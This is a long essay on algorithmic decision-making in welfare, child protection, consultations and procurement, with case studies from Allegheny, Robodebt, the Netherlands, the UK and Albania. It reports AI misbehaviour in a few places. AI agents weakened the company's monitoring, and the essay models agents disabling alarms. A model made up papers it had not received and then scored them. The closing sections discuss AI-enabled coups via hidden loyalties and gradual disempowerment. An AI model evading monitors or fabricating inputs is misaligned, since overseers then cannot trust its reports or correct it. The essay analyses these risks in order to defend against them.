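The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps child welfare hotline workers decide whether a call should lead to an investigation. It uses county records about everyone in the case, including records of earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. One statistical model estimates the chance that the county will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the same child. The software turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker only the highest score among all the children on the call. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but needs a supervisor's approval.

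Because of the fault, some database queries returned zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. Where workers had a real choice, they investigated the following shares of calls:

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all calls | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
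| Score of 11 to 15, when the score was correct or too high | around 30% |

Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. When the placement score on the screen was more than 12 points too low, they were still as likely to investigate a high-risk call as if it had carried the label. They were worse at noticing when a score was too high. Calls labelled by mistake were only nine percentage points less likely to be investigated than labelled calls in general, perhaps because workers had to ask a supervisor before dismissing them. Some of those families may also have been just under the threshold, so investigating them was not necessarily a mistake.

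The visits that followed support the workers' judgement. When they investigated calls with an underestimated score of 11 to 15, more than half of the families later received services, compared with 15 per cent for other calls in that range. County staff also decided who needed services, so these figures are not an independent measure of danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still open the original records, which held the correct history, and they had learned to read them before the score was introduced. In 2020 it was not yet known whether later recruits would do as well. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page still describes the tool as in use, so after ten years many of the staff have probably never done the job without it.

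*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which the county's call screeners received minimal information about how the tool worked, found it unreliable and made a collaborative game of learning more about it. *Better Together?* (2025) reproduces the screen used in another American county, which gives staff more information. The screen lists every child's score beside a chart of how often children with each score enter foster care within two years.

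A high score is an estimate of risk, and a worker may rightly decide against a visit if an investigator saw the family last week. The 34 per cent of labelled calls that workers dismissed should therefore not be counted as errors. The tool did change which calls workers investigated. After its introduction, the share of the highest-risk calls they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent, while the share for all calls stayed at about 45 per cent.

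Workers also made the results less unequal than the scores alone would have. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, calculated what would have happened if the score had settled every case. The county would have investigated 67.9 per cent of the Black children and 50.0 per cent of the white children whom callers reported, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. That was only slightly smaller than the 7.8-point gap before the county had a tool.

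The same analysis gives reason for caution about claims of accuracy. Its first version found that the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers. After the county supplied corrected data, the tool was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could say which was better. They add that accuracy here means predicting the outcome the tool was built to predict, which was not what the workers were trying to do.

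Staff elsewhere have given scores less attention. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman et al., 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers considered only very high or very low scores. When a score contradicted them, they said it gave too much weight to a family's past and missed the context, and they seldom changed their decision. They did not object to algorithms in principle. Their reasons may have been good, or they may have been excuses for decisions they had already made. It is impossible to tell which from the transcripts without knowing what later happened to the children.

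### Three categories for Poland's unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer interview to sort unemployed people. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, when the clerk asked about the main obstacle to returning to work, the program offered 22 possible replies. An algorithm turned the answers and other data into a score and put the person in one of three profiles. About 2 per cent of unemployed people were in the first, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. The profile determined what help a person could apply for.

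Clerks could change the profile but rarely did, perhaps because they agreed with the computer's result, or perhaps because they were too busy or confused to challenge it. A clerk who disliked a result could presumably also go back and choose a different answer from the list, which would not count as a changed profile. In Allegheny, researchers could compare the decisions with a corrected score, but Poland had no correct profile to compare with, because "employability" was whatever the questionnaire measured.

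Unemployed people had even less power to correct the categories they were put in. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling shut many of them out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, they read the questionnaire as evidence of which attitudes the state considered desirable and which it wanted to adjust. A clerk could correct a wrong answer on the form but could not change the decision to reward those attitudes.

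Pressure to change the system came from outside the job centres. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon gathered statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for a right of appeal and for profiling to be based on law instead of internal rules. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, rather than a minister, had to specify the data used for profiling. The government dropped the tool the following year.

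### Robodebt and the limits of checking

Officials on Australia's Robodebt scheme were applying a faulty rule, so checking the computer's sums would only have confirmed the result. The scheme began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare going back to 2010–11. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over every fortnight. As the social policy professor Peter Whiteford explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the debt came from the difference between this average and what the person had reported while on benefits.

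Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and spends the second half on benefits with no earnings. Averaged over the year, the student's income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The student truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, so the computer counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned (an invented rate), it calculates a debt of A$6,500, even though the student owes nothing.

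Before Robodebt, officials investigated such mismatches themselves. According to extracts from the report of the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, published by Self-Employed Australia, compliance officers used to speak to the recipient, examine the file and use their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the recipient received an income figure and a period of work, which might be wrong, and had to supply the details to disprove it. Otherwise the system automatically raised a debt, possibly with a 10 per cent penalty. The government had in effect moved the job of human review from officials to recipients, who had less power to obtain the evidence.

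Several people told the department that something was wrong. In January 2017 its head, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff that the way they assessed income and calculated debts had not changed. The Canberra Times reports that Colleen Taylor, a frontline worker, knew this was untrue and wrote back that Campbell was being misled. Taylor later told the royal commission that nobody had taken her concerns seriously.

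The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which ranks below the courts, had more authority than a clerk but did not stop Robodebt either. According to Bill Shorten, a Labor politician who had long opposed the scheme, tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first of five decisions against it on 8 March 2017. The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging incomes. An appeal would have moved the dispute to the tribunal's second tier, where rulings became public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department could therefore keep collecting from claimants who did not complain, even if it lost every case brought by those who did.

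The Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, also investigated in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry, and that another had misled the social services department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet. The Commission cleared four other people. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

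Income averaging ended in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court found a debt based on it unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the method was inaccurate and did not follow the law on calculating income. A separate public service inquiry found that 12 officials had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times. According to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*, Campbell's breaches included creating a culture that kept people from properly raising problems.

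Compensation has taken longer than the scheme lasted. A first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered, SBS reports, so the average payment will be roughly A$3,800. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment may wait until mid-2028 or later, more than eight years after averaging stopped.

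One way to tell a software failure from a policy failure is to ask whether the result would have been right if the computer had done what its owners wanted. In Allegheny, correcting the database queries would have corrected the scores, but Robodebt's debts would still have been false if its software had worked perfectly. Even an official with plenty of time and no automation bias could have helped only by refusing to apply the rule, and the law on human oversight seldom gives officials that power.

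### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help officials choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Under a harsh rule, parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the benefit for the whole year. The Dutch newspaper Trouw rightly writes that biased algorithms victimised innocent citizens, but removing nationality from the model would only have changed which parents officials checked, without making the repayments any smaller.

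Dutch officials also had stronger legal support than Australian officials, because the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A lawyer at the tax authority advised in 2017 that it should compensate a group of parents, but her superiors did not act on the advice. The government eventually offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each, and it resigned over the affair in January 2021.

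### Amsterdam tests a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to avoid a repeat of this when it built Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model scored each application using 15 pieces of information, none of which was nationality or gender, and flagged those above 0.56. The model learned from the city's past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices.

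The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes how three officials handled each flagged application. One checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff could also refer an application that the model had passed. The city trained them to use the model's information and gave them written instructions not to trust it too much. This human review was thorough on paper, but an investigator could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, so a wrong flag could do harm before the third official corrected it.

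The city first tried the model on old applications, without consequences for anyone. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The second row suggests the model was unfair to foreigners, who were about 30 per cent more likely to face a needless investigation. The third suggests it was unfair to the Dutch, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. Both rows use reasonable definitions of fairness, but when the groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, improving one measure generally makes another worse. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

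To reduce the gap, engineers changed the weight of each past case in the model's training. For people with non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to cases that had needed investigation and more to cases that had not. They did the reverse for Western nationals. On the old applications, this removed most of the gap.

When the city used the model on real applicants in mid-2023, the bias reversed. Dutch nationals were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The city had mainly wanted fewer investigations that found more problems, but it got more investigations and about the same success rate. Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in late November 2023.

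The model's threshold for flagging people was probably part of the problem. More than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas staff normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The pilot also replaced the old screening completely, so nobody could compare the model's results with what staff would have done with the same applications.

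Outsiders criticised the project throughout. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, was shocked to hear in February 2023 that the city planned to score every application, according to Braun, Geiger and Guo in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*. Lighthouse Reports had asked for the code a month earlier, and the city had handed it over at once. Officials therefore ran the pilot knowing that journalists could examine the model. But articles such as Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) appeared eighteen months after the cancellation. The city ended the project because of its own results, though the prospect of publicity may have made them harder to ignore.

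Amsterdam's project was also easy to stop, because the city had promised only to see whether the new method was better. Robodebt was a national budget measure intended to recover money, so ending it meant giving up expected revenue. Even so, Amsterdam's register entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model can judge applications better than a staff member. The entry lists the model as out of use but doesn't explain why the city gave it up.

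### Where the warnings went

Beer's plan for Chile warned a factory first and gave it time to correct a fault before the alert went higher. Robodebt had a step that looked similar, since recipients heard about the discrepancy first and could respond before the system raised a debt. But this time was of little use to recipients who lacked the means to respond. A mill manager had mechanics and spare parts, while a welfare recipient might need payslips from a job that had ended years before. Recipients who did not reply got a debt instead of help.

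Alerts in Beer's plan also went up the hierarchy automatically, whereas in Australia a warning went up only if somebody like Taylor was willing to tell the head of the department that the official statement was wrong. The department could have automated its warnings without much difficulty by counting the debts that the tribunal overturned for the same reason and sending an alert upwards after the fifth.

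The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends something similar, a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to the attention of the department's head. It also recommends better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and a duty on managers to respond. These measures would help more with a fault that leaders had missed than with one they preferred not to hear about, and Taylor's email had already gone to the department's head.

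Chile's scheme had the same limitation. It assumed that faults began in the factories and that people higher up would want to correct them. Robodebt began as a measure approved by cabinet, so a warning passed up the hierarchy moved closer to the people responsible for the problem. In such a case the warning has to reach people outside the hierarchy. This makes the commission's recommendations to publish the tribunal's important first-tier rulings, open the rules and algorithms to independent experts, and consider a body to audit automated decisions more promising. If Carney's rulings had been public in 2017, lawyers for other recipients could have used them.

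Local correction worked best in Allegheny, where a worker could decide a call differently without persuading anyone above the supervisor. But workers compensated for the wrong scores call by call and do not seem to have discovered the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted it if the screen had shown the data used for each score. They suspect, though, that workers might then have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records, which would have made them worse at correcting the scores. A county could avoid having to choose whether to show workers the data by having someone else look for patterns in the overrides. A sudden rise in investigations of families with low scores would be a good reason to check the database.

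### Which systems leave records

These cases do not show how often automated scoring goes wrong, because governments do not hold royal commissions into benefits systems that work. Australia's commission could compel officials to hand over emails and explain them under questioning, but it was set up only because the scheme had failed so badly.

The inquiries are especially likely to miss warnings that worked. If a manager reads a clerk's email, has the rule changed and repays forty people, there is no scandal and probably no public record. The inquiries therefore contain mostly warnings that people ignored. They show how a warning can fail, but they are poor evidence that most warnings fail.

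Bad systems can also go unrecorded. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam looks worse than either because it measured its failure and released the figures. Allegheny County also chose to disclose its software fault. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare, yet much of the best evidence comes from Allegheny. A county that lets researchers in may well respect its staff's judgement more than one that does not, so the success of Allegheny's workers with wrong scores is probably a favourable example.

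## Observations of language models and agents in public administration

The scoring tools in Allegheny and Amsterdam gave each case a number, which researchers could compare with a corrected number or with what an investigator found. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce free-form text. A benefits office could use one to summarise a claimant's file, draft the decision letter or recommend what to do. An agent is a language model connected to other software, so it can also send the letter or stop the payment.

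An auditor can check a score by recalculating it, but a summary has no single right answer. Someone has to read the original file to judge whether the summary is fair, which takes up the time the summary was meant to save.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a claimant's file is forty pages long. The summary correctly states that she missed three appointments and that the office sent her two warnings, but it omits a hospital letter on page 31 that explains all three absences. An official could check every sentence of the summary against the file, find no mistake, and still wrongly stop her benefit.

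A reader can check a false statement, but nothing on the screen shows that something was left out. Engineers could look up why Cyberstride had filtered out a reading, whereas nobody can look up why the model left out the letter. The model might include it if the official worded the request differently. The official can ask whether anything important is missing, but the reply comes from the same model.

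A better check is to have officials read a random sample of files in full before showing them the summaries, because someone who has read the summary first already has an idea of what the case is about.

### Consult and the answers to public consultations

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. Its in-house AI team built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. A language model reads the answers to each question and proposes a list of themes, such as "freedom of choice" in a consultation on advertising unhealthy food. The policy team edits the list. The model then assigns themes to each answer, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

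*Consult*, a May 2025 record of the tool by the science department (DSIT), states that the tool "makes no decisions" and that there is therefore no appeals process. This is formally correct, because officials write the final report and ministers decide on the policy. But a point that never appears on the dashboard is less likely to reach a minister, and the person who made it cannot find out that it was left out.

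The fullest test is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which the team that built Consult tried it on a consultation about reforming disability benefits. 125 reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to 87,738 answers. In the first phase, two people reviewed each of 17,000 answers and chose identical themes 65 per cent of the time. In the second phase, one person reviewed each of the remaining 70,738 answers and left Consult's themes unchanged 73 per cent of the time.

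The evaluation also used the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers:

F1 = 2 × shared themes ÷ (themes chosen by Consult + themes chosen by the reviewer)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8. The average score was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The team concluded that Consult's choice of themes matched the reviewers' choices more closely than the reviewers matched each other.

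This result is less impressive than it sounds because reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with. Suppose two reviewers each change the themes on 27 of the same 100 answers. If they change different answers, they disagree with each other on 54, but each disagrees with Consult on only 27. Reviewers can therefore easily agree with Consult more than with each other, even if its themes are mediocre.

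An earlier and much smaller test avoided this problem. Two policy advisers picked out the themes in 600 answers themselves, and a senior adviser's choices counted as correct. According to DSIT, the two advisers matched the senior adviser on 70 to 73 per cent of themes, and the AI did so on 62 per cent. These figures give no credit for partial matches, and the model was GPT-4o, which is long out of date. A current model would probably do better, but the test shows why it matters whether people start from the AI's themes or pick out their own.

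The reviewers in the larger evaluation were willing to disagree with Consult. On answers submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored only about 0.42 and 0.46 against the two reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 the reviewers scored against each other. In the second phase, its score on these answers rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI took this as a sign that Consult might exceed the usual level of agreement between people. But only one person reviewed each answer in that phase, so nobody knows whether agreement between reviewers would have risen too.

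In the second phase, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. In their judgement, Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. They could see this because they had the full answers, which an official looking at the dashboard totals does not have.

Reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of answers as raising a point that was not on the list of themes. The team considered this low enough to show that the list was sufficiently complete. It may have been, but the figure is an average over 17 questions, and the rate could have been much higher on one of them. For example, 3 per cent on sixteen questions and 28.5 per cent on the seventeenth would also average 4.5 per cent.

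The reviewers' corrections barely changed which themes were most common. A theme moved by half a place in the rankings on average, and only four of 140 moved more than two places. This is good evidence that a minister can use Consult to find out what most people complained about. However, the rankings excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of answers, and an answer can matter even if few people give it. If three people out of 5,000 notice that a new rule would accidentally cut off anyone whose relative manages their money, their answers may be the most useful in the consultation, but a ranking by frequency would put them near the bottom.

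Consult did about equally well on answers from people with and without a disability. Other groups could still be at a disadvantage. A report on a separate tool at the Department for Transport, quoted in Computer Weekly, warns that a language model may do worse on answers that contain poor English or slang.

Reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per answer, which is long enough to read a short answer, and they spent longer on long ones. In the earlier test, the AI took three minutes to do work that took people six hours. If those six hours were one adviser's time for 600 answers, labelling by hand took 36 seconds per answer. Checking every label at 19 seconds each would therefore save roughly half the time, instead of more than 99 per cent. A department can get the largest savings only by leaving most answers unchecked, and DSIT records unresolved legal concerns about the need for all responses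 to be "appropriately read and considered".

As of July 2026, the government planned to roll out Consult fully in 2027 and was offering a waiting list on its sign-up page, *Consult* (2026). Councils have tried a similar tool, PlanAI, on responses to local development plans. In MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a participant calls PlanAI a powerful support tool but no replacement for officers' expertise.

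The published tests of Consult measured agreement, time and cost, but not whether the public's influence on policy changed. A department could test this by giving one team the dashboard and another the full answers, then comparing what the two teams recommended.

### AI that drafts the rules

Some governments want AI to write rules as well as sort the comments on them. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government forecast that this would speed up lawmaking by 70 per cent, though a law drafted more quickly may still be bad.

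ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer had told staff a rule only needed to be good enough. Officials would remain responsible for what the department issued. But a draft, like Consult's ticked boxes, gives the reviewer a starting point, and a lawyer editing it can strike out a bad clause more easily than notice that one is missing.

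American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect, so outsiders may catch what the lawyers miss. This protection is weaker if the agency uses the same language model to draft the rule and summarise the comments. If the model omits an exception that small airports need, it may also leave an airport's complaint out of its summary for the same reason. Officials could guard against this with little effort by reading at least the comments from organisations that the rule directly affects.

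### Albania's AI "minister"

Software called Diella started as a chatbot in January 2025. That September, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Diella would oversee all public procurement and that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

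Almost a year later, Diella had yet to start the job. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Diella would "eventually" help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had not fully explained how. The government had said that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but without a settled procedure, outsiders had little to audit.

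The timetable is also unclear. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, wanted AI in procurement by autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that she said its use would begin that autumn. In November, Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

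Accounts also differ on who will decide. 24 Orë's *Rama* reports that the prime minister is aiming for a procurement process run entirely through AI. But Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* records that when he presented a new procurement model in November, he said technology would support every step and people would still make the decisions. Both could be true if software prepared everything and an official merely signed at the end, but Manheim and Homewood would call that only the appearance of human oversight.

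Rama argued that Diella could not be bribed or intimidated. Software does not take bribes, but people still write the requirements for each tender. An official who wants a particular firm to win a road contract can require bidders to own a machine that only that firm has. Diella could then compare the bids correctly and still select that firm.

Prosecutors have since charged the director and deputy director of the agency that developed Diella with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and they accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 they had not indicted anyone, and the tenders in question did not include Diella's development. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that the investigation was still overshadowing the project on its first anniversary. The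 allegations show why someone outside the agency should be able to inspect the software, though they are not evidence that it is corrupt.

AI could still help against corruption in a more limited role, for example by searching past tenders for firms that take turns winning. An investigator could then check each suspicion against bank records before anyone lost a contract.

### A test of AI in university research evaluation

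A proposal to let generative AI take over part of universities' internal evaluation uses Beer's model. British universities submit research to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise that grades it from one star to four. Only work with three or four stars brings in funding, so universities first have their own staff review papers to decide which to submit. Review groups accounted for about a third of the £430 million cost of preparing for the last round.

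Fletcher, Khan and Fletcher (2025), in *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education*, had ChatGPT grade 822 business and management papers that 11 institutions had submitted to the UK's 2021 research assessment exercise. ChatGPT scored each paper five times out of 100 for rigour, originality and significance, and the researchers averaged the scores. This was an experiment, and no university used the scores to make decisions.

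The researchers could not check the AI's score for any individual paper, because the REF's organisers had destroyed the individual grades. They knew only what share of each institution's work had received each grade. If 40 per cent of an institution's papers had four stars, they ranked its papers by AI score and treated the top 40 per cent as four-star.

Any ranking would pass this test, even a random one, since there is always a top 40 per cent. It would be stronger evidence of accuracy if the four-star line fell at the same score everywhere, but it ranged from 63 at one institution to almost 77 at another, a wide gap when most papers scored between 50 and 70. Part of the variation may reflect bias among the human graders, as Fletcher and colleagues suggest, but a test without individual grades cannot distinguish biased graders from poor AI scores.

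Eighteen papers appeared twice because two institutions had submitted each one. The AI gave 15 of them (83 per cent) the same grade both times. Two of the other three fell below three stars, the threshold for funding, in one grading but not the other. Matching grades show that the AI was consistent, but not that its grades were correct.

In Beer's terms, the proposal puts AI inside System 3, which manages the normal running of an organisation's units. The AI would handle the routine papers, and people would concentrate on those with scores that are near a boundary or vary widely. This is a sensible use of Beer's idea that filtering should save attention for the cases that need it. But it works only if the unreliable scores are near a boundary or vary widely. An unusual paper that the AI mistakenly scored 45 every time would look like a clear rejection, and no person would read it.

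In early trials through the public chat interface, the model occasionally did not receive the paper. It invented one and scored that instead, "in a very plausible way". The researchers began asking for a short comment with each score to confirm that it had processed the real paper.

Fletcher and colleagues conclude that AI can take over this work without harming the organisation as a whole. Their experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it involved only papers and grades, not a working department. It also adopts only one function of Beer's model, the kind of partial adoption he warned about in Chile. A department that tried the scheme could show authors a low score and give them a few weeks to respond before managers saw it, similar to Beer's recovery period.

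### Agents and the channels that report on them

When software produces a summary or a draft, an official can catch its mistakes before they affect the public. An agent's mistake can take effect immediately, and perhaps hundreds of times before anyone checks, so the people responsible for the agent rely on logs and alarms. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring.

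An alarm should not depend on the system it monitors, because silence could then mean either that all is well or that the alarm is off. Suppose an agent that pays benefits makes a serious error on 2 days in every 100, and that there are no false alarms. If an independent alarm catches 90 per cent of these errors, about one quiet day in 490 has an undetected error. Now suppose the agent can switch off the alarm, and has done so on half of the days when it makes a serious error. The alarm then catches only 45 per cent of the errors, and about one quiet day in 90 has an undetected error. Managers would also see half as many alerts and might conclude that the agent had improved.

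An ordinary test could miss this. If an engineer planted errors to check the alarm, the alarm would catch nine out of ten, because planting an error does not switch it off.

A benefits office can keep its channels separate with fairly ordinary measures, such as comparing the agent's account of its payments with the bank's records and keeping the alarm's settings on a computer the agent has no permission to change. Complaints from claimants should reach a person without passing through the agent, since a model that misreads a certain kind of claim may also misread complaints about those claims.

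The bank's records are independent of the agent, but they show only that a payment stopped, not why. The office would therefore still need the agent's own log as evidence to check against other sources. A second AI could read far more of that log than any official, but it would be a useful monitor only if it did not make the same mistakes as the first, and two copies of the same model probably would.

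### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Separate alarms help people notice when an agent departs from its instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise even if every AI system followed its instructions and nobody staged a coup. They argue that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does most of their work, the government has less reason to do so.

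Competition would drive the change. A ministry that insisted on human clerks would be slower than one that used AI, and a firm that insisted on human workers would lose customers. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have more reason to listen to them than to its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so people would lose influence over politics and culture as they lost it over the economy. People would still vote, but their votes would have less and less effect on what the government did.

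During the October 1972 strike in Chile, truck owners forced concessions from the government by refusing to drive, while factory workers helped the government survive by continuing to work. If the trucks and factories had run without people, neither group would have had much bargaining power.

Pensioners are a counterexample. Most states no longer need their labour, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, because they vote and because people care about their parents. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among millions of workers who expect to retire one day, and that there has never been a democracy in which the economy needed almost nobody's work. States that live on oil revenue are perhaps a closer comparison. Many give their citizens little say, but Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil, remained a democracy. This suggests that a country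 should build its protections before it stops needing its workers.

Another objection is that AI could strengthen citizens too. If everyone had a capable adviser that read draft laws and explained whose interests they served, people might organise better than they do now. The advice would keep people informed, but it would give them influence only while institutions still had to respond to organised citizens.

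The argument is also hard to test, because a government that replaces clerks with software may be saving money for hospitals or reducing its dependence on its people, and the two would look much alike for years.

### How AI could help a few people seize the state

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to take the radio station and officials have to carry out the new orders, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove the need to persuade anyone.

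They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to one person. Someone at a developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government then adopts for ordinary reasons. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might resist.

Chile's 1973 coup supports the objection that coups do not need AI. It shows that human refusal is an unreliable protection, but losing that protection would still be worse.

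A more serious objection is that the first route requires a government to hand over its army and civil service in full view of courts, legislators and rival officials, which would take years. Hidden loyalties answer this objection better, because software that appeared to work for everyone would alarm nobody. However, they would be hard to keep secret if several independent teams examined the model, though current methods cannot guarantee that the teams would find them.

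Existing government tools provide almost no evidence on either argument. Consult sorts answers for officials who still write the reports, and Diella's powers are not settled. A trial of a few months can measure whether officials save time, but not whether a government would treat people worse once it could manage without them, because no government can do that yet.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems in government should refuse to help with a coup and should follow the law rather than whoever is in office. This would restore something like a soldier's ability to disobey, but it would also give whoever writes the rules for refusal some power over an elected government. In October 1972, the Chilean government's opponents thought its requisitions were illegal, while its supporters thought they were necessary, so software instructed to follow the law would have had to rely on someone's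 interpretation of it.
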